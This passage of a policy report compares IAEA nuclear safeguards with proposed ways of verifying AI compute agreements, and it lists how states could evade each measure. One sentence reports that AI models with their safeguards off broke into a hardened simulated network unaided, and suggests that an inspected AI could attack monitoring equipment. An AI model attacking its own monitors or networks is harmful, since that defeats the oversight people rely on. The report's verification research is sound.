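| Rokkasho | Plutonium in each part of the plant | Liquid levels, densities and radiation | Losses smaller than the measurement error | Software came late, and shared instruments lacked authentication | The operator, for the sensors it owned |
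| Remote links | Same as for the instruments they served | Data and state-of-health signals | Anything nobody reviewed | War cut power and networks | Whoever controlled the network |
| North Korea | Frozen plants | That the plants stayed idle | Secret enrichment work | The government had the equipment removed | The government |
| Iran | Limits under the 2015 deal | Enrichment levels and work on centrifuges | Changed pipework at Fordow | The government withheld recordings, then had equipment removed | The government |

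In all nine cases, the inspected side or an occupying army could stop the recording. The IAEA usually learned quickly when recording stopped, but it could not restart the equipment without the other side's help.

### Who found the violations

Instruments mostly confirmed operators' declarations and shortened the time between checks, while people, samples and outside intelligence revealed most of the violations. Eight breaches in North Korea and Iran provide a rough test of this pattern.

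| Breach | First sign | What instruments contributed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium, 1992 | Laboratory samples | Nothing, since the work came before monitoring |
| Gap in monitoring at its reprocessing plant, 1993–94 | Broken seals and stopped cameras | The warning, though inspectors needed samples to fill the gap |
| Its enrichment program, 2002 | US government | Nothing |
| End of the freeze, 2002 | North Korea's own letter | Confirmation |
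| Iran's secret nuclear program, 2002 | Iranian opposition group | Nothing |
| Iran's enrichment above 3.67 percent, 2019 | Iran exceeded the limit openly | Confirmation the same day |
| Uranium at sites Iran had not declared | Dust samples | Nothing |
| Altered cascades at Fordow, 2023 | Unannounced visit | Nothing |

The first sign came from samples, inspectors or outsiders in five of the eight cases. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the Iranian case of 2002, in which the National Council of Resistance of Iran exposed the program and IAEA inspections followed.

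The pattern holds, but the test is biased against instruments because it counts only cheating that happened and became public. It leaves out cheating that monitoring probably prevented, such as an earlier start to enrichment in the fuel plant at Yongbyon. Instruments also help inspectors find things, since a seal that keeps an old count valid frees them to look at pipework instead of recounting.

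*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a wider review of the nuclear record, also supports the pattern. It found that the IAEA relied on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspect sites. Safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants when there was no additional protocol. There were no known major failures under an additional protocol, although that record would not include plants that remain undiscovered.

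### What AI verification researchers propose to install

Much of the work on verifying AI agreements builds on two papers from early 2023. One of them, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), compares AI chips to centrifuges. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, much as the same chips can train harmless or dangerous models. Under this proposal, about once every ten days, at random times, software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the model held in the chip's memory. The operator would record each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering, and compare the fingerprints with the records.

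The number of checks follows from the same reasoning as for mailbox declarations. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a year on a forbidden training run. In any 30 days, each of those chips has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one fingerprint, so about 0.3 percent of all the chips hold evidence. For a 90 percent chance of finding one, inspectors need:

checks per year = ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 770

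If better methods let the operator train the same model with a tenth of the chips, inspectors would need about 7,700 checks.

For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, Shavit estimated 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate leaves out resolving false alarms. If 1 percent of the checked chips showed ambiguous damage, an illustrative rate, inspectors would have about 2,300 cases a year to explain.

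Shavit left several problems open. The chip's software can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Inspectors would also need a way to detect a fake training record without seeing the operator's secrets.

Baker's paper, written at about the same time, concluded that chip inspections could cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. It recommended starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. This approach would still require affordable chip checks that protect secrets, which nobody had developed.

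Later work relied less on the chip itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods. For each one that doesn't need the suspected country's permission, it also gives a way to evade it. For example, energy monitoring could reveal a large data center, unless the operator built it inside a power plant. Inspectors could visit a declared data center, but they would probably also need activity logs on the chips to detect a forbidden training run.

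Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot verify rules about data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They propose recording computing either with security features that some AI chips already have or with new hardware added to the network cables. In either case, a jointly built and guarded data center would check the records without showing them to either side. The cost and difficulty of the network hardware at full scale are still unknown.

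*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: features in the chips, devices on the network, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect the layers based on people to be ready first, because many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. In the nuclear record, people found most of the violations, which is another reason to begin with those layers.

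The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt development of AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, so these sites would resemble Rokkasho more than a reactor that inspectors visit a few times a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

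*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the last four above. The table shows how many include each measure.

| Measure | Proposals that include it (of 8) |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Challenge inspections | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 |
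| Security mechanisms on the chip | 4 |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden data centers would become infeasible before the other tasks. Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. The worldwide total is about twice what Shavit assumed, which would double the estimated number of inspectors to roughly 470 if the rest of the calculation stayed the same.

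Syria and North Korea exploited this gap. The IAEA began with declarations of nearly all civilian nuclear material, but for AI chips even a complete list of declared sites would have to start almost from nothing.

### Seals on racks and counts of chips

A seal on a rack of AI chips would show that the rack had been opened, but staff also open racks to make repairs. If they replaced 5 percent of 100,000 chips a year, an illustrative rate, they would break a seal about 14 times a day. As with the vault of uranium cans, an electronic seal could log each opening without showing whether the technician swapped one chip or removed several.

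Seals would work better on equipment that stays closed, such as stores of spare chips, cabinets holding the inspectors' own devices, and racks that an agreement requires to stay off. Scher and colleagues' draft would require that chips whose use inspectors cannot verify be powered off and continuously checked to confirm they stay off. This resembles the freeze at Yongbyon, where seals and cameras worked well for eight years.

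The technical literature treats seals as a supplement to other monitoring. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) assumes that seals alone cannot stop a highly capable state, so cameras, sensors or guards must also monitor the equipment. Nobody appears to have published a trial of seals on working AI racks.

Counting chips would be the equivalent of counting fuel bundles. Inspectors can identify a particular chip by its serial number, while a bundle counter cannot identify a particular bundle. But a chip gives off no radiation that a detector at the door could pick up, so someone has to scan or read each one. Most proposals would start the record of chips at the factory, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. A count at the loading dock would then be a check on that record.

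*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions. The counterpart to a plant's list of nuclear material would be a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data center. Krawec rated its feasibility as low for now, because no central body can require it. A public database of news, patents and shipping records was rated highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anybody's permission.

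Export control officials have a related method, the auditor-directed video walkthrough, in which an inspector tells staff over a video link where to go and what to show. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this as relatively established but relatively invasive. A changing code protected the IAEA's telephone checks of its early electronic seal, but an ordinary video call has no such code. An operator could show chips in a different building, or borrow some from another site for the day, unless the inspector also checked serial numbers and the location.

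### Workload logs that the operator cannot rewrite

Mailbox declarations have the most direct counterpart in a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, on every connection between a data center and the outside world.

1. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data.
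2. The inspectorate receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectorate picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, then repeat the declared computation to see whether it gives the same result.

If the operator has misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰), however much traffic the data center handles. The measurements in the South Carolina trial, by contrast, would have caught four false assemblies only about 15 percent of the time. But if the operator misreports one record in a million, 3,200 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. The agreement would have to define how much hidden computing matters, just as the significant quantity defines how much nuclear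 material matters.

Digital records have two advantages over fuel assemblies. The operator can keep a copy for inspectors to check, so it does not have to delay a shipment. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to anticipate future methods as well as current ones.

In a data center, the cost of storing data would take the place of the cost of holding stock. A 100-gigabit connection running at full capacity carries about 1.1 petabytes (1.1 million gigabytes) a day, or nearly 400 petabytes a year. Real traffic would be lower, and the operator could avoid storing data that it can reproduce exactly.

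The taps cannot show what happens inside the data center if the results never cross the tapped cables. An operator could run a secret workload and carry the results out on a disk, so inspectors would also need to control who and what leaves the building. Similarly, the bundle counter needs cameras and seals to cover the pool behind it. Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult, because AI hardware does not always produce identical results.

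Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Amodo, a hardware company, is already building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with instruments for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

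Outsiders cannot see from the nuclear record how well seals and cameras resist attack, and the Lucid trial could fill that gap. But testing one rack in a friendly laboratory is very different from testing a data center whose owner wants the test to fail.

### State-of-health signals and who owns the sensors

The stream of hashes would also serve as a state-of-health signal. If it stopped, the inspectorate would know that a tap had failed or that someone had interfered with it. Cankaya also proposes sensors that monitor the servers for suspicious radio signals or sounds and send only an alarm.

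As with IAEA equipment, inspectors of AI data centers could not tell from a missing signal whether the cause was innocent. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every technical error as cheating, but that a cheater could exploit a habit of excusing errors. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, and test the system to learn which errors are common.

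Operators also have reason to worry about faults, because a dishonest inspectorate could design devices to fail deliberately and leak one bit of secret information with each failure. At the 800 failures a year calculated earlier for 10,000 devices, the leak would be at most 800 bits (100 bytes) a year, which is far too little to steal a model but enough to answer some sensitive yes-or-no questions. Cankaya therefore proposes a limit on faults, above which the two sides would investigate.

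Adding authentication to shared instruments at Rokkasho after they had been designed was costly. The tap design is meant to avoid this by giving each side equipment it trusts. The inspectorate could supply the device that computes the hashes. A splitter made of fused glass fibers, with no electronics, would send the operator a copy of everything the device transmits. The operator could compute the same hashes from its own data and confirm that the device was sending nothing else.

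This design requires both sides to trust only the splitter and similar simple parts, which they can inspect. Cankaya writes that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. If that is right, independently owned instruments with a visible output are a better model for data centers than the jointly used instruments at Rokkasho. That model has not yet been proven secure against a determined state.

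### Access routes and evaluators inside AI companies

Access rules for data centers could follow those for cascade halls by setting a route past the racks, requiring covers on sensitive equipment, and keeping photographs of the cabling in a sealed cabinet. Another option, which Shavit suggests, is to take randomly chosen chips to a neutral site after removing the storage, so that inspectors never enter the building. But chips in transit would be out of use for days, and inspectors could not see how the operator had connected them.

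*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspections as ready to use now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form of AI audit, which combines short-notice visits, destructive chip tests, and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

AI companies have already tried something close to resident inspection. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

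These evaluators may see more of a company's daily work than an IAEA inspector sees of a plant, but no treaty backs their access. The company invites them and agrees on the scope of their work, and no government has to answer to an international board for what they find. A company could end the arrangement without any state withdrawing from a treaty, whereas a state must give three months' notice to leave the NPT.

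IAEA inspectors compare an inventory with a declaration, whereas the evaluators study models and safety practices, which have no physical quantity to measure. The evaluators also cannot tell from their access whether the company or its government has another, undisclosed data center.

Still, experience at Rokkasho suggests that having people on site is valuable. Evaluators who already know a company's systems could help test network taps or chip inventories before any treaty exists, when a false alarm would lead to a conversation with an engineer rather than a dispute between governments.

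## Where AI compute differs from nuclear material

Many researchers doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Common objections were that software is hard to monitor, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, that private companies lead the field, and that governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that it is useful to find out which nuclear methods would fail for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the differences are matters of degree. Some matter far more than others, and a few make chips easier to check than uranium.

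### Computing leaves nothing to measure afterward

Plutonium emits radiation, so a detector at a door can register it. It cannot be copied, so removing 8 kg from a store leaves 8 kg less there. Nuclear work also leaves traces that last for years. Samples that inspectors took in 1992 contradicted North Korea's account of what it had done in 1990, and dust at Fordow showed how far Iran had enriched uranium.

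A chip gives off nothing distinctive, and it looks the same after a training run as before. Baker found no obvious counterpart in AI to dust sampling. The run produces a model, stored as a file of numbers called weights. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Frontier models can take up terabytes, which may make copying somewhat easier to notice, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Even so, a two-terabyte model, an illustrative size, would take only about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection.

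Advocates of monitoring reply that inspectors should track the chips, which are physical objects. Computing time is also a little like material, because a day of a chip's time used for one job cannot be used for another. A run uses electricity and produces heat while it lasts.

These replies work only while monitoring continues. After a gap in a data center's records, nothing at the site would show inspectors what had happened, leaving them in the same position as the IAEA with Iran's rotor tubes. Backup power, spare sensors and local storage would therefore matter more in a data center than in most nuclear plants, where inspectors can measure the material again. Accounting cannot help with the copying of model weights, which only good security can prevent.

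### The same chips do permitted and forbidden work

Eight kilograms of plutonium concern the IAEA whatever their stated purpose, but the danger from AI chips depends on what they compute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA's credibility rests on physical checks, such as counting centrifuges and measuring isotopes. Without an equivalent, an AI agency would have the IAEA's form but not its means of verification.

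Shavit's comparison with centrifuges is the closest nuclear parallel. However, reactor fuel differs from bomb material in its percentage of uranium-235, which an instrument can measure through the wall of a pipe, while no instrument outside a server can measure how dangerous a model is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work, and it cannot identify what a model is learning.

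Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting. The operator declares its large workloads, and inspectors check that these account for all the computing the chips did. For example, 100,000 chips provide 9 million chip-days over 90 days. If power readings suggest that the chips were busy for 8.9 million chip-days, and the declared work covers only 8.6 million, then 300,000 chip-days are unaccounted for, enough to run about 3,300 chips for the whole period.

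This is a material balance, and it has the same weakness as the one at Rokkasho. With a standard deviation of 1 percent, inspectors would only just notice this gap. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, though they acknowledge that smaller uses of a powerful model might also be dangerous.

Accounting is a reasonable way to check rules about quantity, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. But a ban on training models to write malware would also require inspectors to test the models. Baker and colleagues warn that existing risk tests are limited, and that writing technical rules that achieve their purpose is still an unsolved problem. The nuclear record offers little help with rules of this kind.

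### Training takes weeks and copying takes minutes

The IAEA's timeliness goals range from one month to one year. They roughly match the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon parts if it had already prepared everything else, as NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. Chips need no such conversion. The time is spent on the training run, and the model works as soon as the run ends.

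The largest projects take months, but a smaller forbidden run might take 30 days and fit between two quarterly visits. If a reviewer checked remote data every week, the inspectorate would have at least 23 days to respond before the run ended.

Responding to a violation is the harder part, because an AI company could finish its training run before any governing board reached a decision if the board moved at the pace of the responses to North Korea in 1993 and 2003.

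Some engineers would build the response to a violation into the chip, which would stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its license. A delay would then hurt the violator instead of the inspectorate. The IAEA cannot switch off a reactor remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that these chips still need research, and that countries importing them would resist giving a foreign government the ability to disable them. One proposal would require a majority of a group of governments to approve certain training runs, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

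Governments could achieve some of this without new chips by agreeing on penalties in advance. With those penalties and remote links, an inspectorate could probably keep up with training, but not with copying, because no realistic timeliness goal is shorter than half an hour.

### A threshold that falls every year

The IAEA has defined a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg for decades, but the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year because developers find better methods and data.

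Recent estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a given AI capability vary widely. For training, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement. For running models, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold for all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute later models needed to match earlier ones fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025.

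The table applies some of these rates to a model that takes 10,000 chips 90 days to train. The last column shows when 16 chips, the limit for unmonitored groups in MIRI's draft treaty, could train it in 90 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5,000 | 2,500 | 9.3 |
| 3-fold | 3,300 | 1,100 | 5.9 |
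| 10-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 2.8 |
| 50-fold | 200 | 4 | 1.6 |

If the significant quantity of plutonium fell tenfold a year, it would drop from 8 kg to 80 grams in two years, and accounting could not safeguard any reprocessing plant. Hidden stocks would also become more dangerous over time. At the same rate of decline, an operator that hid 100 chips when a forbidden model needed 10,000 would have enough two years later.

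Some evidence suggests that the rates overstate the problem for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that growth in computing budgets may explain much of the measured improvement, because some methods help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI reports that in one of the paper's comparisons, a newer model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Someone with few chips would therefore gain less than a leading company. But the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates their results across five orders of magnitude.

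Small developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, that kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. A company could train a large model, never release it, and distill it into a smaller one below the threshold. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the large training run, unless the company had finished it before monitoring began.

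Regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that experts revise it regularly, using tests that show when a model reaches a known level of ability with less compute than before. Lowering it keeps the rule up to date but gives inspectors more to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored compute must grow over time or be large from the start. A threshold of 100 chips would include sites far too small for satellites to find.

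Rules for the most advanced models would still apply to a few enormous sites, because the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. But rules meant to prevent anyone from having a particular AI capability would work for only about 20 months to nine years in the example, and a monitoring system might take that long to build.

### Secrets in files instead of machines

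The centrifuges at an enrichment plant are secret, so six governments negotiated the routes inspectors could take through the cascade halls. The machines in a data center are mostly commercial products, and the valuable secrets are weights, code and data, which an inspector cannot see by walking past a rack. Data center operators should therefore find it easier to admit inspectors than centrifuge companies did.

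Monitoring instruments are a bigger security problem in data centers than in enrichment plants. An enrichment monitor reveals little about the centrifuges, whereas a network tap sits on the cable that carries the secrets. A leak could also do more damage, because stolen model weights are ready to use, while a spy who glimpsed a centrifuge would still need years of engineering to build one. Data centers also process information about their customers, so monitoring could conflict with privacy laws, which is not a problem at enrichment plants.

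Governments have accepted inspectors close to their most sensitive technology when the precautions were good enough. Baker gives the example of American and Russian inspectors, who counted the warheads on each other's missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' design. Monitors stationed at the edge of a site were not allowed inside. Baker also cites a 1998 IAEA history that reported no substantiated case of the agency disclosing safeguards information since 1970.

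In a data center, hashes and a guarded computer facility would replace the soft covers. Engineers can test both on ordinary servers before any treaty exists, so the secrecy problem looks solvable. But the equipment would have to be much more secure than a nuclear camera, because one successful attack on it could expose an entire model.

The AI under inspection might also be the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that these two models, with their safeguards off, broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

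### The leading states would have to accept checks on themselves

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarizes the bargain behind the NPT. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology.

An AI agreement with the same structure would leave out the United States and China, and with them most of the largest data centers. An agreement that covered them would require both governments to accept much more intrusive checks than they have ever accepted from the IAEA.

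Baker writes that the nuclear powers volunteered some of their commercial plants for safeguards because other countries feared that these would put their own industries at a disadvantage. This is a weak precedent, since the nuclear powers chose the plants and could withdraw material. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent. From the late 1980s, the two sides told each other where they based their missiles and let each other's inspectors check. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest of these systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations. The treaties also depended on good relations, and Russia paused inspections under the last of them in 2022.

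The United States and the Soviet Union had a strong reason to accept these checks because each could destroy the other. Hatz describes a study in which Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to Soviet suspicion that it would preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable, and that an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers similarly understand what they would gain from restraint.

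Governments' attitudes to inspection can change. According to the IAEA's own history, which Baker cites, governments would once have regarded unannounced inspections as an inadmissible violation of their sovereignty. Politics is still the most serious difference between the two fields, because better instruments cannot overcome it and can only make an agreement easier to accept for governments that already want one.

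### Where compute is easier to check

Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, while much of the world's nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas, which inspectors can measure only approximately. If 3,000 of 100,000 declared chips were missing, 99 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 were missing, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance, which is still feasible. The checks would have to confirm that each chip was genuine, and they would not find undeclared chips.

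Large data centers are also harder to hide than centrifuge plants because they use much more power. A secret plant that makes one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium a year would use about 31 kilowatts on average, assuming 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, an illustrative figure for good centrifuges. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses more than 300 times as much, and all of that power becomes heat. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for the heat with infrared cameras, though an operator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

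No published study gives a false alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Operators may also be able to spread a run over many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents. In one of these projects, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models. For now, the largest runs remain much easier to find than a small enrichment plant.

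Monitoring a data center would be simpler because there is no radiation. Neutrons would not corrupt the cameras, and technicians could replace a broken sensor the same day. A data center operator can switch off a rack and open it, so inspectors could add equipment years after construction at a much lower cost than in a reprocessing plant.

The greatest advantage is that so few companies make advanced chips. Uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread across many countries, but as of 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated production of the most advanced chips, and its only competitors were Samsung and Intel. Inspectors could start their record of chips with these manufacturers, and governments could require them to build in monitoring features.

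This advantage may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the advantage could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. It also cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.
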